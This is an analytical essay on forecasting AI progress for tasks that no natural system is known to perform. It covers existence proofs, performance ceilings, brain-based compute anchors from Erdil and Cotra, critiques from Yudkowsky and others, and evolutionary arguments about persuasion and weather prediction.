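# Forecasting AI on tasks that no natural system has shown to be possible

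## What counts as an existence proof, and which tasks lack one

Many forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do, how well, and when are based on a comparison with the human brain. The brain is a physical object that sees, talks and plans, so some machine should be able to do those things too. This comparison does not help with tasks that nothing in nature performs. Forecasters still need to consider such tasks because several of the hopes and fears about advanced AI involve them, such as far better prediction of world events or greater persuasive ability than any human has.

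In 1990, no computer could recognise a face in an ordinary photograph as well as a friend of the person pictured, or predict the weather in a given city 30 days ahead. A forecaster asked whether computers would ever do either had much better evidence that the first was possible, because almost every adult recognises hundreds of faces, in well under a second, with a brain that weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts. The light that reaches the eye therefore carries enough information, and a physical system can extract it with no more matter, energy or experience than one person has. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, uses this kind of observation to set upper limits on the computing power and training data that a machine should need.

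Long-range weather forecasting had no comparable existence proof. Nobody had found a person, an animal or an instrument that could do it, so anyone predicting progress could not tell whether the task needed a bigger computer or better measurements, or was impossible. Meteorologists did have theoretical reasons, based on how the atmosphere behaves, to put the limit at about two weeks, but they had no working example to confirm it.

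In mathematics, an existence proof establishes that some object exists, often without giving a way to construct it. Erdil and other forecasters use *existence proof* to mean a working example in the world which shows that some physical system can do a task. A *demonstrated task* is one that some natural system, usually the human brain, already performs at the level in question. An *undemonstrated task* is one that no known natural system performs at that level. As with many mathematical existence proofs, the brain shows that face recognition is possible without showing how to build a face recogniser.

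### Ceiling and headroom

An existence proof covers a task only at the level some natural system has reached. Human play shows that chess is possible, but not that it can be played as well as today's best programs play it. *Superhuman isn't well specified*, an online essay about the vagueness of that word, gives ratings on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for chess players: about 1500 for an average serious player, 2837 for the best human and 3700 for the best programs. Engineers built programs that play at 3700 without any natural example to copy.

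The *ceiling* of a task, *c*, is the best performance that any system could reach with the information available. *Headroom* is *c* − *h*, where *h* is the best human performance. The human example shows that *c* is at least as large as *h*, but not whether or by how much it is larger.

Chess is a rare case where we can put a number on how far the best humans fall short of perfect play. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander measures this gap with handicaps. When computers first beat the best humans, a one-pawn head start was enough for the humans to win again. The handicap has since grown to 2.4 pawns, so the gap is at least that large, and perhaps larger, since engines may still be improving. Nobody could have measured even this minimum gap before chess engines existed.

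Alexander is mainly concerned with forecasting world events, where he can estimate the ceiling on skill only loosely. It must be above the best human's performance, if only because the best human has bad days, and below perfection, because some events depend on quantum effects that no one can predict. He thinks the debate should be about where in that range the ceiling falls.

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that presents AI as a "normal technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chess is a misleading example. Humans lose at chess because they calculate slowly, and Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks reward speed in that way. For predicting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests, they expect a high *irreducible error*, which is the error that remains however good the predictor is, because the outcome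 is partly random or no one can measure its causes. They say trained humans are already close to that limit. They may be right, but the absence of a superhuman persuader in nature is little evidence of how much humans can be surpassed, since nature never produced a 3700-rated chess player either. Their claim needs evidence from contests and experiments.

In an interview with EFF, the digital-rights group, Narayanan distinguishes two reasons for human limits. Doctors are limited by how much medical research has discovered about the body, while writers, he suggests, have hit a ceiling. The definition of a ceiling has to mention the information available, because a new blood test would raise the ceiling on diagnosis without making any doctor or machine smarter.

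### Possible, computable, and by a given date

The argument "the brain does it, so AI will" combines three claims: the task is possible, a computer can do it, and AI will do it by some date. An existence proof establishes only the first.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) disputes an assumption that most people in the field make without noticing, that if a task is possible, a computer can do it. Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists about the brain. But a computer runs algorithms, an algorithm implements a mathematical model, and they argue that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system as complex as a human being. Their opponents appeal to the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which says that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that even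 if it holds, simulating the brain would require the governing equations and starting state of some 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, makes a closely related assumption: that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources. It too calls this a conjecture, though a widely accepted one, and mentions a dissenter, the physicist Roger Penrose, who has proposed that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can reproduce.

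The gap between "possible" and "computable" is real but narrower than Landgrebe and Smith suggest. They have a good case against copying a brain particle by particle, but it is much weaker against a machine that does one thing a brain does, because such a machine need not model the brain. A pocket calculator adds up a column of figures without simulating a human brain. Landgrebe and Smith themselves grant that partial models can be computed, and they cite the mostly correct syntax of large language models as an example. For some tasks, working algorithms have already settled the question. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, gives the example of picking out each cat in a photograph, which people find easy, and says that algorithms came to match humans at this kind of task in the 2010s.

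His comparison also shows that an existence proof gives little information about when machines will be able to do a task. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, which people find very hard to do in their heads. Recognizing cats took some sixty years longer. Someone who argued in 1955 that machines would one day see, because brains do, would have been right but couldn't have told from that argument when it would happen. Predicting a date also requires assumptions about what computing power will cost, how much money people will spend on the problem, and how hard it will be to find the right algorithm.

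A working machine shows that a task is possible and that a computer can do it, and it settles when a machine would first do it. For an undemonstrated task, all three questions are open. Two forecasters who are arguing about the date may find that one of them doubts the task can be done at all.

### Where the working examples come from

The most useful existence proofs come from tasks that a single brain can do, such as vision and speech comprehension. One person does these in seconds after a childhood of practice, so the forecaster knows that the task is possible and roughly how much time and practice it takes.

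The existence proof for science is a population of brains rather than a single one. Modern physics took many people several centuries, working with libraries and instruments. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, and that knowledge and tools account for the difference in power. Science has therefore been shown to be possible, but the resources it required are enormous and hard to estimate, and matching one brain would not be enough for a machine to match what the whole population does.

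The institution also keeps improving, so it is an awkward standard. Genewein and colleagues point out that people could in principle match any machine at any task by first building the machine and then using it. To rule this out, they require a superintelligence to at least outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

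Some examples involve no thinking. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape through chemistry alone. This is good evidence that the chain and its surroundings determine the shape, but it doesn't show that anyone can work out the shape beforehand. The atmosphere also produces the weather of day 30, but only on day 30, which is too late for a forecast. One limit on any superintelligence, according to Genewein and colleagues, is that an experimenter has to wait for a process to happen when nobody can simulate it precisely enough. Weather is one of their examples. Protein folding is easier to predict because the same chain generally folds the same way each time, so past cases are a guide to new ones.

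Humans perform other tasks, but not at the level in question. The main example is persuasion. People change each other's minds every day, but nothing has been shown to do it better than the best human. In the EFF interview, Narayanan doubts that any "magic piece of text" could persuade people of something they never wanted to believe. The level to beat is the best performance ever, by anyone. *Superhuman isn't well specified* asks whether a machine deserves to be called superhuman if it outperforms every living radiologist but not one who has died. Whatever the answer, the dead radiologist is still an existence proof, because her performance showed that level was possible.

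The last group is tasks that nothing known performs, such as day-by-day weather forecasts a month ahead. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) makes a similar distinction, between tasks that humans can learn and tasks that no human can. It puts estimating a speaker's face from a voice recording in the second group, and notes that narrow AI systems can already do such things. The two distinctions differ slightly, since protein folding is beyond any human but happens in nature. Still, the voice example is a reason not to assume that a task is impossible because nothing known performs it.

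Tasks that mathematicians have proved impossible need a class of their own. The standard example is the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. No amount of computing power or ingenuity will change this, whereas the lack of an example of a month-long weather forecast leaves open whether one is possible. Genewein and colleagues list the halting problem in the same table as the speed of light and the finite precision of measurements, but concede that such limits make it no easier to say whether a superintelligence could cure ageing. This is partly because an impossibility proof covers only what it states. Turing's theorem rules out a test that works for all programs, but software engineers use tests that work for a great many of them.

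### The problem of description

Whether a task counts as demonstrated depends on how narrowly someone describes it. Mathematicians prove hard theorems every year, so "prove a hard theorem" is a demonstrated task. "Prove the Riemann hypothesis", an 1859 conjecture with implications for how the prime numbers are distributed, had no existence proof until 20 November 2026. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge released a proof that day, which he had found with the AI model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Until then the hypothesis might have been false, in which case no system could have proved it. A forecaster in 2025 could have called the task demonstrated or undemonstrated, depending on the description used, without making a factual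 error.

A task lacks an existence proof when it differs from the known examples in a way that bears on its difficulty. No brain has recognised your sister in a photograph that will be taken tomorrow, but that task is no harder than recognising her in existing photographs. Proving the Riemann hypothesis did differ from proving earlier theorems, because good mathematicians had tried for more than a century and a half and failed. People who take an umbrella when the sky goes dark are predicting the weather, but this doesn't show that a 30-day forecast is possible, because small errors have far longer to grow over 30 days than over an hour. Applying this test takes judgement, and two careful people can disagree about a case.

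Forecasters can at least agree on what they are judging. *Superhuman isn't well specified* suggests stating who the human competitors are and how much the performance may cost. It gives the example of o3, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since overtaken. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, o3 scored 87.5%, against about 64% for the average paid online worker. But it attempted each puzzle 1,024 times, at a cost of around $3,000 a puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. Whether o3 counts as better than human therefore depends on how much it is allowed to spend.

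Persuasion tasks vary in even more ways. They differ in how firmly the listener holds the view, whether the persuader knows the listener's history, and whether the listener knows that the persuader is a machine. Success can range from a different answer on a questionnaire to a major change in someone's life. The essay describes a hypothetical system that is better than every human at getting people to donate $5 but worse than humans at getting them to join a monastery. Calling this system "superhuman" at persuasion would be fair for small donations but misleading about persuasion in general.

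The wording of a question can change published forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), compares two answers from one large survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of this 69-year gap reflects a real difference, because full automation requires employers to adopt the machines as well as engineers to build them. But the report also finds that framing the same definition differently can shift the estimates by ten to fifteen years, which no fact about AI explains.

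A tighter definition does not always solve the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity", which its writers define by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave a 95% chance of parity by 2040. The question will have a clear answer, as a forecasting contest requires, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that the answer will be very weak evidence about whether AI can replace professional workers, which is what most readers would take "parity" to mean.

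The weather question from 1990 also needs rewording. Anyone with an almanac can forecast 30 days ahead that Cairo will have no rain on a given day in July, and they will almost always be right. The task with no working example in nature is to forecast a particular day's weather a month ahead more accurately than the long-run average for that place and date.

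## What forecasters infer from the human brain

For a task that people can do, a forecaster can estimate how much computing the brain does, how long it takes to learn the task and how much experience it needs. A machine should then be able to do the task with the same amount of computing, time and experience. A *brain anchor* is an estimate of the computing power or data a machine needs, based on what the human brain uses.

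Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP measure an amount of computation, like kilometres driven, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure speed.

### Erdil's four limits

Erdil wrote his essay in March 2025 for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. He was concerned with tasks that people could do and AI could not do at all. A forecaster has no useful trend to extend for such a task, since every past score is close to zero, and forecasters who judged the future by what AI could already do had missed whole new abilities. Erdil proposed starting from the brain instead. For any mental task a person can do, he argued, the following should be enough to build a neural network that does it:

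- **Running it:** 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a common estimate of the brain's computing speed.
- **Training it:** 10²⁴ FLOP. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, and 10⁹ × 10¹⁵ = 10²⁴.
- **The learning algorithm:** much less than 100 megabytes, because evolution had to fit it into the genome. Finding it should take much less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP of evolutionary search, a figure Erdil bases on the thermodynamic limit to how much useful computing could have happened during evolution.
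- **Data:** as much as a person takes in over a lifetime of learning.

These are upper limits, because the brain shows that this much is enough for a system organised like a brain, and an engineer with a better design might need less. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on hardware for very large AI models, treats the brain more like a minimum. It starts from the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses and suggests that human-level intelligence may need a network with 10¹⁵ parameters (adjustable numbers), or even 10²¹, because real neurons behave in more complex ways than artificial ones. One working design cannot show that designs that need less computing would fail. But the complexity of neurons is a fair reason to doubt Erdil's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If imitating a real neuron takes thousands of artificial operations, the brain does more computing than he estimates, and the upper limit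 is higher.

Erdil thought that AI companies could already meet his limits on running, training and data for most tasks. Training runs had passed his limit of 10²⁴ FLOP about two years earlier. Since the models of early 2025 still fell short of people in many areas, he concluded that they lacked a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. The largest known training run that Epoch AI lists, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times Erdil's limit.

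Nobody knows how much more searching it will take to find one. Erdil therefore spreads the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude (factors of ten) between the computing that the field had already spent and evolution's 10⁴⁵ FLOP. He puts the amount already spent at between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. From 10³⁰, 15 orders of magnitude remain, and he expects the total to grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade, which covers three of them:

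P = 3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

He halves this in case the model is wrong, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true figure is higher because companies, unlike evolution, can make up for a poor algorithm with a longer training run and spread the cost over every copy of the trained AI.

Other reasonable inputs give similar answers. Starting from 10²⁶ gives 3/19, or about 16%. The thousandfold growth is plausible for a leading company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025, and five years at that pace would multiply it by more than a thousand. The industry as a whole has grown more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Five years at that rate would multiply it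 by about 100, and using that factor would make Erdil's figure 13% before he halves it.

The even spread is harder to defend, because no fact about brains supports treating the answer as equally likely to lie between 10³¹ and 10³² as between 10⁴³ and 10⁴⁴. Erdil chose it because he had no good way to narrow the range. The upper end has a better basis, since evolution did produce the algorithm.

### The same calculation without a brain

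None of Erdil's limits apply to tasks that no brain performs, such as forecasting a particular day's weather a month ahead or persuading people better than anyone ever has. Running a system that does such a task might take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s or 10²⁵. A lifetime of training may be enough to match a human persuader, but nobody knows how much more would be needed to surpass the best one, or whether any amount would be enough. The necessary data may not exist. A child's eyes supply enough information for learning to see, but weather stations and satellites may not supply enough to forecast the weather a month ahead. Evolution never produced an algorithm for either task, so a search using 10⁴⁵ FLOP might not find one.

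Erdil's calculation now needs two more inputs:

P = *p* × 3 / (*U* − 30)

Here *p* is the probability that the task is possible, and 10^*U* FLOP is the most compute the forecaster thinks the search could take. For a demonstrated task, *p* is 1 and Erdil sets *U* at 45. The brain doesn't determine either value for an undemonstrated task, so the result depends on the forecaster's own assumptions about both. Even if *p* is 1, the calculation gives 10% when *U* is 60 and 3% when *U* is 130. If *U* has no limit, the calculation fails because a probability can't be spread evenly over an infinite range.

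For some undemonstrated tasks, the task itself sets an upper limit on the computation needed. Chess has a finite number of positions, so a large enough computer could find perfect play by working through them all. A program that generates every possible proof in order of length will eventually reach any proof that exists. These limits are usually far too large to help predict when AI will do the task.

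Engineers can also use the brain as a source of training data. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training AI models on recordings of brain activity, because any human mental ability that the models lack must be somewhere in the brain, though it acknowledges that the recordings capture this activity only approximately. Engineers can't get such data for forecasting the weather a month ahead, because no brain is known to be able to do it.

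### Cotra's anchors and Yudkowsky's objection

Forecasters were using the brain this way long before Erdil, and the most detailed attempt dates from 2020. Ajeya Cotra, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, asked for comments on a long report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and warned that its numbers were "very much in flux". She wanted to know when a developer could afford to train *transformative AI*, a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She took the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computing had gone into "training" it. There are several defensible answers, which Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains one by one. Cotra gave each a weight:

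| Anchor | What training would take | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computing a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-scale network, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-scale network, with feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
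| Neural network, long horizon | The same brain-scale network, with feedback within 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | The computing done by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The *horizon* is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that, on average, each had the computing power of a nematode worm. She gave the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that all the anchors were much too low.

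The largest median is 10¹³ times the smallest, so comparisons with the brain narrow the estimate only a little. To get a date, Cotra also had to forecast what developers could afford. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing required every two to three years, that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and that spending on a training run would stop growing at 1% of the largest economy's GDP. In her model, transformative AI had an 8% chance of arriving by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

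Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, attacks the method through imagined conversations with people who had used it. He expects machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually, because brains show that the problem has a solution, but he denies that anyone can get a date from this. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain does 10 trillion operations a second. He predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and human-level AI would arrive with them. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

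According to Yudkowsky, the date depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of the available computing and almost no information about the other two.

Yudkowsky also thinks that brains and machines use computation too differently for a comparison to help. Nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which engineers could first supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, because people know how differently cells and chips use energy. Yudkowsky argues that comparing FLOP would look just as silly to someone who knew how each system uses computation. For example, a typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a vast number of things at once, while a chip can do far more steps one after another. He also expected the anchors'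 estimates, which are based on today's methods, to usually be too high, because researchers keep finding methods that need less computation.

Holden Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends the report while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms he has heard. He values the anchors for bounding the date and doesn't expect them to identify a year. This defence works for part of the method. The brain's 20 watts are useless for predicting a date, but they prove that 20 watts can be enough for what the brain does. Erdil's limits on running and training a model are claims of the same sort, and Yudkowsky's objection doesn't refute them. Erdil's 10% chance by 2030 is more vulnerable because it depends on measuring human researchers' search on the same scale as evolution's, a comparison Yudkowsky explicitly rejects.

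By early 2026 Cotra's central date looked much too late. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander mainly blames her estimate of algorithmic progress. She assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but they have become about three times as efficient each year. Over a decade, the first rate gives a 14-fold gain and the second a 59,000-fold gain. Her estimate came mainly from a study of how much less computation newer image classifiers needed to match one from 2012, an easy task on which progress was slower than at the frontier of AI. When John Crox put more recent growth rates from Epoch AI into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030. Alexander finds that the choice of anchors mattered much less, because the high and low ones roughly cancel and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

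Alexander credits Yudkowsky with expecting AI well before 2050, but notes that the change of method Yudkowsky anticipated had not arrived. The forecast went wrong because it misjudged the speed of human research, which nobody could have estimated by measuring the brain. The episode supports Yudkowsky on that point.

Some forecasters no longer base their estimates on the brain. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) credits brain-based forecasts with a surprisingly good record, but uses trends in test results to estimate how much computing human-level AI requires. Its main data come from METR, an evaluation group that rates the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert takes to do it. Cotra now works at METR and uses this measure. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she reports that her January forecasts for the year's progress in software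 engineering already looked much too conservative with ten months left. METR's scale can't rate a task that no human expert can do in any amount of time, so the newer method has the same gap as the old one.

### Does a brain show what a computer can do?

Forecasters who use brain anchors assume that a computer can do what a brain does. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) list three questions that divide people who expect AI to transform society from those who doubt it, including whether non-biological intelligence is possible. They argue that technical knowledge of today's AI does not settle these questions.

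Landgrebe and Smith, who doubt that anyone could obtain an adequate model of the brain, also have an argument about learning from data that depends on *ergodicity*. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over many parallel ones, so a long enough record of the past is a fair sample of the future. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble described by Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a player who keeps going will typically lose about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95.

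Standard machine learning theory guarantees good performance on new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human behaviour and its surroundings are not ergodic, so new situations always differ from recorded ones and the guarantee never applies.

People also learn from a past that differs from the future, so they have no such guarantee either. Yet Landgrebe and Smith agree that people can respond well to situations for which nothing has prepared them. The brain therefore shows that a physical system can cope without the guarantee, and Landgrebe and Smith need another argument that no computer could. They argue that mathematics cannot capture how the brain does it. Rapaport replied to an earlier version of this claim, from their book, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He argues that they show at most that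 current mathematics is inadequate, and that AI only has to match the brain's results. Human drivers have accidents, so a machine could match them without predicting everything on the road.

Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on text sequences absent from their training material. Six weeks after the date on their essay, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams reports Alpöge had found with Claude. Claude could not have been trained on that proof, because it did not yet exist. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics follows explicit rules, and that their main argument is about open-ended activities such as conversation. This would protect the main argument, but the prediction as they wrote it is wrong.

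Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues object on different grounds in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They find it useful to think of cognition as computation, but say they have proved that building human-like cognition by learning from data is *intractable*, meaning that the computing required grows so fast with the size of the problem that it soon exceeds any realistic supply.

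Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can collect examples of situations and of how people behave in them. The engineer has to find a program below a certain length that picks a suitable behaviour more often than chance. The margin over chance can be small, but it must not shrink too quickly as the problem grows. They argue that any method for doing this would also solve a problem that computer scientists know to be intractable. In that problem, the solver gets examples with yes-or-no labels and has to decide whether some short program predicts every label or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss.

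In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out that the proof allows the examples to follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. Some of those patterns are unlearnable, such as the output of certain cryptographic functions. Human behaviour has much more structure, as when people's chess moves follow the rules of chess. Guerzhoy argues that if the proof worked, it would also show that no system can learn to tell bright images from dark ones, or to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection. Neural networks have learned to classify those photographs.

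Guerzhoy argues only that the theorem leaves open whether a machine can learn human-like behaviour from data. The brain provides some further reason for optimism, because evolution produced human cognition with finite resources. An intractability result describes how the resources needed grow as problems get larger, not how much a problem of one particular size needs.

That figure may be misleading, though, for a reason that *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines. Whether evolution produces intelligence on one suitable planet in ten or one in ten billion, anyone who asks how easily it does so must live on a planet where it succeeded. Its success on Earth is therefore poor evidence about how often it succeeds. Philosophers call this an *observation selection effect*.

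The effect weakens only Erdil's limit on search. That limit, 10⁴⁵ FLOP, covers evolution on a single planet. If evolution succeeds on only one planet in 10¹⁰, a search like evolution's would need about 10⁵⁵ FLOP on average, and his 20% would fall to 12%. The limits on running, training and data don't change, because they are based on a brain that exists, however unlikely it was to evolve.

Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence that the selection effect does not distort. Octopuses and crows evolved strong problem-solving abilities separately from humans, and humans could have existed to ask the question even if those animals had never evolved such abilities. Reaching that level therefore probably did not take extraordinary luck. There is no similar evidence about the later steps to human language and science. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the objection is weaker or fails entirely, depending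 on unsettled questions about what people can infer from their own existence.

### What a missing anchor leaves open

When people can do a task, the brain is strong evidence that the task is possible, and good evidence that it does not take an astronomical amount of computing. Estimates of that amount could be wrong by several orders of magnitude, either because neurons do more than Erdil assumes or because evolution was lucky.

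The human brain sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the computing needed for an undemonstrated task. An estimate of "at most 10²⁴ FLOP of training" becomes "unknown", not "more than 10²⁴". For example, chess programs that play far better than any human run on an ordinary laptop, which does far fewer than 10¹⁵ operations a second. A forecaster who assumed that superhuman chess must take more computing than a brain does would have been badly wrong.

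There is also little reason to think that the brain is close to the best possible learner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes the balance between computing power and data that works best for AI models and applies it to the brain. If that balance holds for brains, a brain would need about 10,000 times more data than a person encounters in a lifetime to make the best use of its computing power. This suggests that machines could outdo people at some kinds of learning, but it does not show which tasks leave room for improvement.

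The more likely evolution would have been to produce a brain that does a task if it could, the more strongly the lack of such a brain suggests that the task is impossible.

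## What evolution and the history of technology show

No animal has evolved a telescope, but this was never a reason to think telescopes impossible, because seeing the moons of Jupiter would have helped few animals leave more offspring. Hearing, by contrast, is useful to so many species that if every animal were deaf, a forecaster would have good reason to doubt that hearing was possible.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts numbers on the difference. Let *p* be the probability that a task is possible, as a forecaster judges it before looking for natural examples. Let *q* be the probability that, if the task is possible, nature would have produced a system that does it and people would know about that system. There are two ways to end up with no known example. Either the task is possible and nature (or our knowledge of nature) missed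 it, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*), or the task is impossible, which has probability 1 − *p*. The revised estimate is the first probability divided by the total:

P(possible, given no known example) = *p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)]

Take a forecaster who starts at 50%. If *q* is 0.8, the estimate falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. If *q* is 0.05, it becomes 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.5), or about 49%, so the forecaster has learned almost nothing. Other starting points give these results:

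| Starting estimate | *q* = 0.05 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 5.3% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 48.7% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 81.8% | 64.3% |

In every row, the missing example multiplies the odds that the task is possible by 1 − *q*, so a *q* of 0.8 divides them by five. Even then, a forecaster with strong independent reasons to think a task possible can still conclude that it probably is, as the bottom row shows. A low *q* barely changes the estimate and gives no positive reason to think the task possible. In the version of Erdil's calculation for undemonstrated tasks, the chance of success by any given date is proportional to *p*, so a fall in *p* from 50% to 17% cuts that chance to about a third of what it was.

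Nobody can measure *q* for most tasks, and the values above are only illustrations. Biologists can sometimes estimate it roughly from how often an ability has evolved. Powered flight arose separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, which suggests that it evolves fairly readily. If no animals flew, that would have been good evidence that flight was impossible. For an ability that has never evolved, or has evolved only once, a forecaster has to consider what might keep it from evolving.

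### Why evolution misses useful things

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) propose a test for human enhancements, such as a drug that improves a healthy person's memory. The test, which they call the *evolutionary optimality challenge*, is to explain why humans have not already evolved the change if it would be an improvement. Someone who has no good explanation should suspect that the change has a hidden drawback. Bostrom and Sandberg describe three kinds of good explanation.

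Evolution fitted the human body to the life of a hunter-gatherer, but the trade-offs have changed and some of the compromises no longer make sense. The brain is about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. A baby's head also has to fit through the birth canal. A larger brain, or one that used more energy, might have led to starvation when food was scarce, or to the death of mother or baby in childbirth before surgeons could perform caesarean sections. Today the extra calories would cost very little.

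Another is that natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, while people also value happiness, music and having only as many children as they want. The clearest example is contraception, which works against reproduction but which many people consider an improvement. Bostrom and Sandberg compare the human engineer to a mediocre technician who could never design a car but could convert a BMW into a crude device for collecting rain.

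Evolution cannot build some things. Cells make their parts out of proteins, in water, with small packets of chemical energy. Adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface takes more than 6.1 electronvolts, about 20 times the energy most enzymes have available for a single step. No animal has diamond teeth, a titanium skeleton or silicon chips in its brain, however useful these might be. Evolution can also miss a useful trait because the steps toward it are harmful. Bostrom and Sandberg think our ancestors would have been better off with no appendix, but a smaller appendix is more prone to infection than a larger one, so gradual shrinking would have done harm before it helped. Other useful traits may need more generations than there have been.

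Bostrom and Sandberg warn against using this last kind of answer too freely, because evolution has often achieved with primitive means what engineers cannot do with the best equipment. Showing that evolution lacked the engineer's method is also not enough. If cells could have reached the same result another way, a forecaster still has to explain why they never did. Even a good answer only removes one reason to expect failure. In Bayesian terms, it lowers *q* and leaves the forecaster's estimate near the original *p*.

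The heuristic needs some adjustment for machines. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) repeat the worry behind the heuristic, that attempts to improve complex and poorly understood evolved systems often fail or backfire. This is a serious problem for a memory drug, which acts on a living brain. An engineer building a separate machine does not have to worry about upsetting the brain's other functions. The machine can also fill a warehouse and use as much power as a town, so most of the compromises that shaped the brain do not apply to it. The lack of a natural example is therefore usually weaker evidence against a machine than against a drug.

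There is an exception when the obstacle is a lack of information. If nothing in a person's voice or face indicates what they will do next year, a bigger brain would not have helped our ancestors predict it from those cues, and more computing power will not help an AI do so.

### Persuasion, mathematics and weather

Of the undemonstrated tasks that people worry about, persuasion has the strongest evolutionary argument against it. Humans have always lived in groups, and someone who could win allies, attract a mate, calm an angry rival or argue for a larger share of the food would have tended to leave more children. Bostrom and Sandberg's point about differing goals has little force here, because successful persuasion serves the persuader's own goals and also improves reproductive success. If a somewhat different brain could have been far more persuasive with few drawbacks, evolution had many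 generations to produce it. No such person is known, which suggests that the best human persuaders may already be close to the limit of what is possible, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe on other grounds.

This argument applies best to the kind of persuasion that our ancestors practised. They spoke face to face, mostly to people who had known them for years and would continue to know them. A trick that worked once could ruin a reputation, so selection would not have favoured every such trick. An AI system that talks to a stranger for ten minutes has no long relationship to protect. It can also hold millions of conversations at once, record them all and compare thousands of ways of making the same point. No change to a single brain could have given an ancestor that kind of experience.

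Natural selection may also have had little time to improve people's ability to persuade strangers through text, because complex language exists in only one living species and writing is only about 5,000 years old.

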